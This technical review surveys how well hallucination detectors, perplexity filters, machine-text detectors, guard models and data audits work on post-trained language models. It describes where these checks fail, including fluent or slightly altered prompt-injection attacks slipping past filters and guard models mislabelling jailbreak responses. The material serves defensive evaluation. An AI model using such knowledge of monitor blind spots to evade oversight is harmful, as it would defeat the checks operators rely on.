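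Agents take many actions before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for single steps would not be enough to judge the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, all of them are right only 36% of the time. In real tasks the steps are not independent, since an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that found agents overconfident and argued for measuring calibration over the whole course of a task. It also cites a report that an agent's uncertainty predicts failure only near the end, when an operator has little time to intervene.

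## Tests of hallucination detectors that compare several sampled answers

An operator who cannot read a model's token probabilities, or does not trust them, can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This check depends on variety among the answers, which preference tuning tends to reduce.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the best-known check of this kind, semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A second language model groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.

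With ten samples, the entropy of the groups ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when no two agree.

The simplest way to find each group's share is to count its answers. The standard version instead adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in each group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two versions performed about equally well, so the method loses little when an API doesn't return probabilities. Grouping is a more common source of error. In one of the paper's examples, the second model separated answers that dated a television launch to 1998 from answers that gave 1 October 1998, which made a consistent model look uncertain.

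Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant in some samples and a different variant in others. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats every time because it learned a common misconception.

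One test of semantic entropy used six chat and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, biomedicine, search queries, Wikipedia facts and arithmetic. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). All six models had gone through post-training, so post-training does not always remove the variety in sampled answers that the method depends on.

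Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on longer texts, using biographies written by GPT-4. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The entropy of these answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

### How often all the answers agree

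Mingyi Liu argues in *The Alignment Tax* that post-training often makes such detectors useless. Liu sampled ten answers of up to 40 tokens to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA and measured the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all ten answers fall into one group. The rate was 40% when Liu grouped answers by word overlap and 79% with embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Semantic entropy is always 0 when all the answers fall into one group, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. This follows from the definition, so the experiments can only show how often the answers form a single group and whether post-training causes it.

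| Model | Grouping method | Questions | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | Word overlap | 200 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | Word overlap | 200 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | Mutual implication | 200 | 6.0% to 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | Word overlap | 200 | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | Word overlap | 200 | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained, up to 200 tokens | Embeddings | 200 | 33.5% |
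| Zephyr: base, after SFT, after DPO | Word overlap | 200 | 0.0%, 1.5%, 4.0% |
| Tulu 3: base, after SFT, after DPO and RLVR | Word overlap | 200 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.5% |

The increase for Qwen3 14B is too large to be chance, and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. But the base model's higher number is not necessarily a better signal. If nearly every answer looks different, nearly every question gets a high score, and the detector again barely distinguishes between questions. Liu reports no AUROC for the base models. The matched pair of Llama 2 models that Cox and colleagues tested is better evidence of harm, since the AUROC there fell by 8 to 10 percentage points.

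The choice of grouping method matters as much as the choice of model. Liu's word-overlap method treats two answers as the same if they share at least 40% of their two-character sequences. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" easily pass this test, although they contradict each other. The original method groups answers by mutual implication, which put all the answers in a single group on at most 9% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for word overlap. Mutual implication may instead separate answers that should be grouped together, because two long answers that agree on the main point rarely imply each other in every detail.

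Grouping answers by embeddings is no more stable. Liu compared two embedding models on the same 50 questions. The first found a single group on 78% of the questions and the second on 92%, but their group counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.03. This is better read as disagreement about which questions have uniform answers, which is what a detector has to identify, than as Liu's independent confirmation that answers are uniform. A slightly stricter threshold also lowered the first model's rate from 78% to 14%.

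The 40-token limit also raises the rate of single-group results. On 50 questions, grouping by word overlap put all of Qwen3 14B's sampled answers in one group for 32% of questions at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so part of this drop doesn't reflect differences in the facts. Raising the sampling temperature helped less. In another test of 50 questions, the rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5.

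### Which training stage reduces variety

Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO and not to supervised fine-tuning, based on the Zephyr models. But the rates for these models correspond to only zero, three and eight of the 200 questions. The average number of groups, which uses all the questions, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages had about the same effect. In the Tulu 3 models, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Qwen3 14B had by far the largest loss, but its developer has not published the checkpoints needed to trace the loss to a training stage.

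Liu also argues that DPO removes the variety between answers but leaves much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. Results from the Zephyr models do not suggest that DPO preserves token entropy better than semantic entropy. From the base model to the DPO model, the average entropy of the token probabilities fell by 34%, while semantic entropy fell by only 13%. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because using ten samples limits how high semantic entropy can be.

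### When agreement is a problem

Agreement among sampled answers is a problem for a detector when the answers are wrong, so a single-cluster rate alone does not show that the detector fails. Liu found that Mistral 7B's answers to "What language does Cuba speak?" all agreed, as they should for a question the model reliably answers correctly.

Let $u_R$ be the share of correctly answered questions on which all samples agree, and $u_W$ the same share for wrongly answered questions. In the best case, every wrong answer with some disagreement scores below every right answer. A wrong answer with full agreement ties with the right answers that also have full agreement, and it scores above all the others. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

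$$(1-u_W) + \frac{u_R\,u_W}{2}$$

If the samples all agree for 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. At 79% the limit is 0.52, so the detector is nearly useless. The limit is higher when agreement is more common among right answers. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and its samples agree on 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the limit is 0.945. The single-cluster rate, the share of all questions on which the samples agree, is 58% in this case. Liu advises operators not to rely on sampling when that rate exceeds 5%, which would rule out this detector. A rate of 5% allows an AUROC of 0.95 even if agreement is equally common among right and wrong answers.

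To estimate $u_W$, an operator needs questions with known answers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related figure, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. For Qwen3 8B, this share was 25% on TriviaQA and 44% on a set of short factual questions in Chinese. For Baidu's ERNIE 21B, it was 14% and 23%. An operator who accepts every unanimous answer would accept many errors, and how many depends heavily on the questions.

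### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

Agreement among the sampled answers cannot fully explain Liu's results. When Liu grouped the answers by mutual implication, more than 90% of the questions had at least two groups, but the AUROC was still only 0.50 to 0.51. For questions whose answers formed several groups by word overlap, the AUROC was 0.572. Something else must also weaken the signal, most likely the choice of questions.

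*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, with five samples per question, and found an AUROC of 0.58. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model was nearly as consistent when it was wrong as when it was right. This independently replicates the weak result. It does not show that post-training is responsible, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat with confidence even before post-training.

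On ordinary factual questions, post-trained models have done much better. Yu, Niu and colleagues, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sampled 16 answers per question from instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, averaged over four datasets. Further training with RLVR on 10,000 questions, a short run compared with the training of a commercial reasoning model, changed these averages by at most 0.02.

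*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel) tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Nemotron families. It measured the share of 100 further samples that agreed with a model's answer. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this share had an average AUROC of 0.836 and an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.655 and 0.197 for the average token probability of the response. Agreement was therefore a much better guide to whether an answer was correct than the token probabilities of a single long response. A reasoning model's uncertainty may be visible only when it answers again with different reasoning.

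| Test | Questions | AUROC of agreement or semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Trivia, biomedicine, search queries, Wikipedia facts, arithmetic | 0.79 |
| Ma, Pan and colleagues | TriviaQA and Chinese factual questions | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Yu and colleagues | Four sets of factual questions | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Zollo and colleagues | Mathematics, science and trivia | 0.84 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | 0.58 |
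| Liu | TruthfulQA | 0.50 to 0.64 |

The tests differ in models, numbers of samples and grading, so small differences in this table mean little. But the gap between TruthfulQA and the other sets is large, and it fits the limits that Farquhar and colleagues placed on their method. Liu's highest value, 0.64, came from Mistral 7B with longer answers, so the signal is sometimes present even on TruthfulQA. Misconceptions may not be the only difficult case. *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combines many signals, relied most on semantic entropy, which reached only 0.595 on its own.

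None of these tests compared a base model with its post-trained version on both misconceptions and ordinary questions, which would show how much of the weakness comes from each cause. None covers a current frontier model. Zollo and colleagues warn that checking for agreement fails when a model is consistently wrong, and a larger share of a stronger model's remaining errors may be consistent.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Drawing 100 answers from a reasoning model takes 100 times as much as drawing one. Using fewer samples reduces accuracy, although not always by much. For the Llama model in Yu and colleagues' study, the AUROC on one dataset was 0.69 with eight samples and 0.74 with 32. Developers can also train a probe to predict from one answer how much sampled answers would agree, which moves most of the compute to training.

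### Token entropy as a fallback

Liu proposes using token entropy, which takes less compute, when all the samples agree. The operator computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every position in a single answer, then averages these values. The average reflects how many tokens had substantial probability at each step, so it can differ between two questions that both produce ten matching answers.

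Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the TruthfulQA questions whose sampled answers formed a single group and 0.587 on the rest, where it was hardly better than semantic entropy. In another of Liu's experiments on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.622 for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.490 for Qwen3 14B, so an operator cannot assume that this weak signal is present. Liu also found that higher entropy was associated with errors in half of the 24 question categories and with correct answers in the other half.

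The results were better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the highest token entropy in an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the half of Qwen3 14B's answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Answer length predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.849 and an accuracy of 96.0% on the shortest half of the answers. Liu found that token entropy added almost nothing to a prediction based on length. Long solutions probably indicate hard problems or failed attempts, and token entropy may largely reflect the same thing. Length was close to useless on TruthfulQA, so it can't replace token entropy in general.

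### Scores from the raw logits

Ma, Pan and colleagues keep the sampling and grouping but replace the group's entropy with a score based on logits. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the chosen token has a logit of 25 and the only alternative has 15, the chosen token's probability is 0.99995, the same as if the logits were 18 and 8. They argue that the higher logits indicate a question closer to what the model saw in training. They average the negative logits of the chosen tokens over each answer, then over the answers in the group, and treat a lower result as higher confidence.

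When all samples agreed, this score had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.67 for Qwen3 8B on the two datasets, and 0.66 and 0.59 for ERNIE. The average is about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy. (Liu gives the improved value as about 0.565, apparently by treating a gain of 13 percentage points as 13% of 0.5.) Over all questions, the gain over semantic entropy was 3 to 6 percentage points.

Ma, Pan and colleagues did not compare their score with ordinary token probabilities, which might have captured part of the same signal. They also acknowledge that the training loss does not fix the absolute size of the logits. Further training could therefore shift the logits without changing any probability, and a threshold fitted earlier might fail. The method also needs the raw logits, which the APIs of closed models do not return.

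### Training models to disagree when they are wrong

Ordinary RLVR gives every wrong answer the same reward of 0, so a model loses nothing by repeating one wrong answer in every sample. Yu and colleagues change this by rewarding agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. For each question, the model produces eight answers. Let $Q$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $a$ be the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. The reward is

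$$Q + \lambda\,\bigl[\,Q\,a + (1-Q)(1-a)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose four answers are right, three share the same wrong answer and one gives a different wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, each right answer scores $1 + 3/7 = 1.43$, each of the three matching errors scores $1 - 2/7 = 0.71$, and the isolated error scores 1. Training therefore favors right answers most, then isolated errors, then repeated ones.

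When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness term from the reward, accuracy on HotpotQA, their training dataset, fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because the model could earn a high reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

With both terms, average AUROC over four datasets rose from 0.747 to 0.834 for Llama, from 0.788 to 0.868 for Qwen and from 0.743 to 0.805 for Mistral. The gains were smaller on new datasets. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.913 on HotpotQA but only from 0.736 to 0.767 on a set of search queries. AUROC improved by similar amounts with other measures of agreement, so the training changed the answers themselves and did not just suit one formula. None of the four datasets focuses on misconceptions, where it matters most that models stop repeating the same error.

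The method improves accuracy less than ordinary RLVR does. Llama answered 19% of HotpotQA questions correctly before training, 31% after ordinary RLVR and 27% with the new reward. The weight $\lambda$ may be partly responsible, since it rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. If one of eight answers is right and the other seven all differ from each other, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer earns $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, each wrong answer therefore earns more than the right one on the questions where the model most needs to learn the right answer.

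Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated sampling in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* by training Qwen3 8B to list several answers in one response. The reward counts the correct answers in the list, and a second version also penalizes the squared error of the confidence the model states for each answer. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis with confidence 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.3 each.

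The test used medical cases that may have several acceptable diagnoses. After ordinary RLVR, only 62% of the diagnoses in a set of three separate samples were distinct. After training for lists, all of them were distinct, and the score for correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 to 0.79. The three answers together took 677 tokens instead of 1,191. The model with ordinary RLVR gave 99% distinct diagnoses when asked for a list, so much of the variety came from the request itself. Training for lists mainly made the list more accurate, raising the score from 0.67 to 0.79.

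When a model was trained to list several diagnoses, its top one was correct in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for a single answer after ordinary RLVR. But on programming tasks, training to list several answers raised the accuracy of the first answer from 29% to 49%.

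## Tests of perplexity filters, text detectors, guard models and data audits

Unlike detectors that compare answers sampled from a model, perplexity filters, text detectors and data audits score existing text, and guard models classify it. Filters, text detectors and audits rely on a gap between the scores of two kinds of text. Post-training can widen or close that gap, and its effect depends on whether it changes the scoring model or the model that wrote the text.

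### Perplexity filters

In symbols, the whole-prompt filter that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023 rejects a prompt of $n$ tokens when

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) > T$$

The windowed version applies the same test to the most surprising block $B_j$ of $w$ tokens:

$$\max_j\left(-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i\in B_j}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right) > T_w$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats and 20 attack tokens that average 9. The whole prompt averages 4 nats, while a ten-token window inside the attack averages 9. If the whole-prompt and windowed filters both use a threshold of 5 nats, only the windowed filter rejects the prompt.

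In the 2023 tests, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of attacks, and the windowed filter missed none. The whole-prompt filter rejected fewer normal instructions, 6.3% on average compared with about 9% for the windowed filter.

Jain and colleagues used only chat models as scorers, but two of them, Vicuna and Guanaco, offer a hint of how post-training matters. Both are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. The whole-prompt filter rejected 11.1% of normal instructions with Vicuna as the scorer and 5.7% with Guanaco, even though the team had set a separate threshold for each model. Since the base model is the same, the difference must come from the fine-tuning or from how each model formats its prompts.

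Nothing in post-training directly keeps the probabilities of prompts accurate. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss of supervised fine-tuning as a sum over the tokens of the reply, given the prompt. Reinforcement learning also rewards replies, so any change in a prompt's perplexity is a side effect. An operator can avoid it by scoring prompts with a separate base model, which stays the same when the developer retrains the chat model that the filter protects.

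Attacks written in fluent text can pass such filters. The near-perfect catch rates from 2023 also come from a fixed set of attacks, which is a weak test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests of several defenses, including a perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5. The attacks were instructions hidden in emails or documents that the model reads while working for a user. The general lesson was that many defenses that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attack. The paper recommends protection at several layers of a system. A filter in this setting must also score whatever the model retrieves, and emails, tables and code probably vary more in perplexity than typed instructions do.

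### Adding up small deviations

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, replace the fixed window with a running total. At each position they compute $H_t$, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, this time over the prompt instead of an answer. They compare it with the entropies over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. Let $\hat\mu$ be the median of those entropies and $\hat\sigma$ a measure of their spread, 1.48 times the median distance from $\hat\mu$. The running total starts at zero and follows

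$$Z_t = \frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. If $Z_t$ takes the values 0.5, −0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, then $W_t$ is 0.5, 0, 1.0, 2.2 and 3.1. The negative second value cancels the first small rise, and the three moderately high values that follow add up.

If further training raises all entropies by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor, recomputing $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ cancels the change, but it would not cancel a change that affects ordinary prompts and attacks differently.

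The test used 1,012 attack prompts from five published methods. For each of six chat models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the attacks. The whole-prompt filter was therefore bound to fail, so the test shows what the other two can still detect. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1.

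| Scoring model | Whole-prompt perplexity: AUROC | Best windowed perplexity: F1, AUROC | Running total: F1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.77, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.80, 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.83, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.91 |

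The gain comes from the running total, not entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied a running total to the ordinary negative log probabilities of Llama 2 7B, F1 rose to 0.87 and AUROC to 0.92, better than with entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

The Llama 2 chat models were trained with RLHF, while Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Windowed perplexity separated attacks from harmless prompts better with Vicuna, but the running total had a higher AUROC with Llama 2. The table therefore gives no clear sign that preference tuning makes a model a worse scorer. A direct test would compare a base model with its own post-trained version as scorers, which neither this test nor the 2023 test did.

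At the threshold with the best F1 for Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the alarms were for attacks. Together with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. If only 4% of prompts were attacks, about six in seven alarms would be false. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, since the harmless prompts in this test were chosen to have perplexity similar to that of attacks. Even so, the detector is better suited to flagging prompts for review than to rejecting them.

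Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.81 when it checked every prompt. When it checked only the prompts that the running total had picked out, it made 42% fewer calls and had an F1 of 0.82. With Llama Guard 2, calls fell by 34% and F1 stayed at 0.73. They chose the settings that cut the most calls on this same stream, so the reduction on new traffic will probably be somewhat smaller.

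### Detectors of machine-written text

A text detector usually scores passages with its own model, so post-training affects detection mainly by changing the model that wrote the text. Post-training can make that model's output less varied and more predictable, which may make it easier to tell from human writing.

The basic quantity is the negative log probability of each token, $S_t$, which researchers call surprisal. Perplexity uses only its average. Two passages with surprisals of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 4, 0, 4 have the same perplexity, although the second is far less even. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector called DivEye to use this unevenness. It computes nine statistics:

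- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of $S_t$, where the last two describe how lopsided the distribution is and how often extreme values occur
- the mean and variance of the step from one token to the next, $\Delta S_t = S_t - S_{t-1}$
- the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the change in those steps, $\Delta S_t - \Delta S_{t-1}$

A small classifier learns from labeled texts which combinations of nine statistics indicate machine-written text. Leaving out the mean, which a perplexity filter relies on, lowered AUROC by only 0.001, while leaving out the entropy of the changes in step lowered it by 0.026. The mean thus adds almost nothing once the detector has the other eight statistics.

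Basani and Chen usually compute surprisal with GPT-2, a base model from 2019 that doesn't need retraining when a new chat model appears. GPT-2 gave an AUROC of 0.88, and five replacements with up to 8 billion parameters gave AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.91 on the same test.

Basani and Chen tested whether post-training makes machine-written text harder to detect, using eight versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The detector DivEye identified text from the base model with 97.33% accuracy, the lowest of the eight. Accuracy was 100% for the versions trained with DPO and for those trained to reason at length. They conclude that post-training consistently makes text easier to detect.

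The direction is plausible, but the difference is so small that it could easily be chance. An accuracy of 97.33% is consistent with two errors in 75 texts or four in 150. The detector had also trained on text from all eight versions. The test therefore shows that a detector can learn to recognize text from post-trained models, but not whether one trained only on base-model text would also recognize it. High accuracy on one family of models does not carry over to every source. On a much broader test with many models and subjects, DivEye classified 26% of the human texts as machine-written.

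DivEye also kept its accuracy when the text came from Llama 3.1 8B at different sampling temperatures, identifying 94% of texts at a temperature of 0.1 and 96% at 1.6, with 50 texts at each setting. If DivEye relied only on sharper probabilities, a high temperature should have removed that clue. However, it also labels random token sequences as machine-written almost every time, so it may detect high-temperature text because it is incoherent and low-temperature text because it is too even.

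Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, found larger effects in both directions. They compared the base model LLaMA-7B with versions after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. One set of models answered technical questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the other followed general instructions. They tested two detectors: GPTZero, a commercial classifier, and Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training on labeled texts. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a passage's tokens are more probable than those a scoring model would typically have sampled in their place. The table gives the AUROC.

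| Model that wrote the text | Technical questions: Fast-DetectGPT, GPTZero | General instructions: Fast-DetectGPT, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base | 0.91, 0.71 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.70 |
| After RLHF | 0.84, 0.72 | 0.91, 0.81 |

On general instructions, both detectors improved at each training stage, partly because the outputs grew longer and both detectors do better on longer texts. The base model often replied in a few words, supervised fine-tuning roughly tripled output length, and RLHF increased it further. The human texts in this comparison were answers by biomedical experts, so the detectors may also have responded to differences in subject as well as authorship.

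On technical questions, the human texts came from the same website as the questions, which makes the comparison fairer. Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 0.91 to 0.84, but with only 100 texts from each source, this drop is at the edge of what the test can distinguish from chance. GPTZero improved after supervised fine-tuning and lost the gain after RLHF. Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF makes text easier to detect, but only their results on general instructions clearly support this.

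Post-training disables a fixed confidence threshold, but its effect on text detectors depends on the task, the length of the replies and the detector. Anyone who uses a detector has to test it on text from current models, with the same lengths and subjects as the text it will check.

### Guard models

If a guard's logits for "unsafe" and "safe" are $z_u$ and $z_s$, its rescaled risk score is

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

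The formula leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. A guard that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.75, and so does one that gives them 0.03 and 0.01.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open guards on 12 benchmarks. On user prompts, average ECE ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the first Llama Guard. On chat model responses, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a guard built on Llama 2. Most verdicts had confidence above 0.9, so moving the threshold would change few decisions. All nine guards date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

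The guards' poor calibration could come from preference tuning, which harms calibration in chat models, or from the fine-tuning on labeled examples that teaches a guard to write verdicts. Liu and colleagues did not compare the guards with the models they started from, so their results cannot separate the two causes. To separate them, researchers would have to train the same guard twice, once from a base model and once from its preference-tuned version.

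Other evidence suggests that classifier training does not in itself harm calibration. In the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on labeled moderation examples made it much better calibrated on the same task. The guards in the 2024 tests judged data from many other sources, and their calibration errors varied widely. WildGuard had an ECE of 0.044 on one set of harmful prompts and 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation data.

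Differences in policy may explain much of this variation. Guards and benchmarks define unsafe content differently, as Liu and colleagues point out. If a prompt is safe under the guard's policy but the benchmark labels it unsafe, a confident "safe" verdict counts as a confident error, and no training method can calibrate a guard for a policy it was never given.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard classified these prompts with an F1 of 0.928 but had an ECE of 0.349. Most of this calibration error must come from correct verdicts with low confidence, unless the two numbers rest on different calculations. An F1 of 0.928 means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot push ECE above the error rate. A temperature that softens the probabilities would therefore worsen such a guard's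 calibration on jailbreaks.

A guard model's calibration also depends on which chat model it checks. On responses to jailbreaks, the first Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.105 when Llama 2 wrote the responses and 0.494 when SOLAR did. Its developers trained it on responses from Llama models, so the style of SOLAR's replies may have been unfamiliar. Llama 2 probably also refused more often, and refusals are easy to classify as safe. Either way, an operator who replaces or retrains the chat model should test the guard again, even if the guard is unchanged.

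### What a blank prompt reveals about a guard

Some guard models are biased towards one verdict even when the prompt has no content. Given a single space as the prompt, Llama Guard 3 assigned "safe" a probability of 0.905, and WildGuard assigned it 0.995. When the prompt was only the word "unsafe", Llama Guard 3's probability for "safe" fell to 0.531, although the prompt contained no harmful request.

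Another test shows that a guard model may score the prompt instead of the response. Liu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify blank responses, which cannot be harmful. The average probability of "safe" was 0.629 after safe prompts and 0.164 after unsafe ones. A chat model's refusal of a dangerous request could therefore get a high risk score because of the request.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to calibrate the guard model without changing its weights. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on XSTest, a small benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts. Contextual calibration divides the probability of each verdict by its probability for a blank input and then renormalizes. Batch calibration does the same but divides by the verdict's average probability over a batch of unlabeled inputs.

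If Llama Guard 3 gives a prompt a 0.30 probability of being unsafe, contextual calibration divides 0.30 by 0.095 and 0.70 by 0.905, which gives 3.16 and 0.77. Renormalizing these values raises the probability to 0.80, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. The table shows the average ECE for five of the guards.

| Guard | Prompts: untreated, temperature, contextual, batch | Responses: untreated, temperature, contextual, batch |
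|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285, 0.263, 0.258, 0.291 | 0.227, 0.194, 0.191, 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161, 0.161, 0.154, 0.213 | 0.240, 0.220, 0.306, 0.237 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 0.227, 0.228, 0.217, 0.295 | 0.261, 0.242, 0.190, 0.233 |
| WildGuard | 0.144, 0.140, 0.241, 0.213 | 0.188, 0.183, 0.208, 0.186 |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 0.114, 0.145, 0.333, 0.146 |

Contextual calibration worked best on prompts for most guards, and temperature scaling worked best on responses. No method lowered any guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts by more than 0.03, and all three methods made MD-Judge's calibration worse on responses.

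WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 0.995 probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200, and the guard then flags many harmless prompts. On OpenAI's moderation data, this raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.338 to 0.587. Batch calibration assumes that a lopsided average verdict reflects a bias in the guard. If every prompt in the batch is harmful, the average should be lopsided, and the correction removes correct information. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249.

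When there are only two possible verdicts, each repair just divides or shifts the log-odds by a constant, so the scores keep their order. An operator who fits a threshold to labeled examples from the service's own traffic would therefore make the same decisions with or without the repair.

### Data audits

The simplest score for a data audit is the average loss on the suspected text, which should be lower than on comparable unseen text. A refinement called Min-k% averages only over the set $E$ of the $k$% least probable tokens in the passage:

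$$\text{Min-}k\%(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising tokens, and training on a passage tends to make those tokens less surprising. Both scores work best when training has raised the probability of the exact text being audited. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do this directly. As Tao and colleagues emphasize, RLVR rewards a model for reaching the right final answer in its own words, so it may not change the probability of the published solution.

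Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, tested the difference in a controlled experiment. They took 128 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and leaked half of them into the training data of Qwen2 7B. In the RLVR runs, the 64 leaked problems made up a tenth of the training prompts. The team then checked whether they could use the loss on the reference solutions to tell the leaked problems from the other 64. One pass of supervised fine-tuning gave the same amount of exposure as ten steps of RLVR, and two passes gave the same amount as 20 steps.

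| Training | AUROC of the loss | AUROC of Min-k% |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, 10 steps | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| RLVR, 20 steps | 0.494 | 0.500 |

The audit easily detected the leak after two passes of supervised fine-tuning, but did no better than guessing after RLVR. RLVR had nonetheless raised accuracy on the pool of training problems from 54.9% to 71.8%, and 59 of the 64 leaked problems had contributed to at least one update.

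After 20 steps of RLVR, the loss on the reference solutions had risen by 0.56 nats for the leaked problems, meaning that the model assigned these solutions lower probability than before. The loss rose by nearly the same amount for the other problems, and the difference between the groups stayed below 0.01 nats. An auditor using a threshold set before the training would have concluded that the model was less familiar with all 128 problems.

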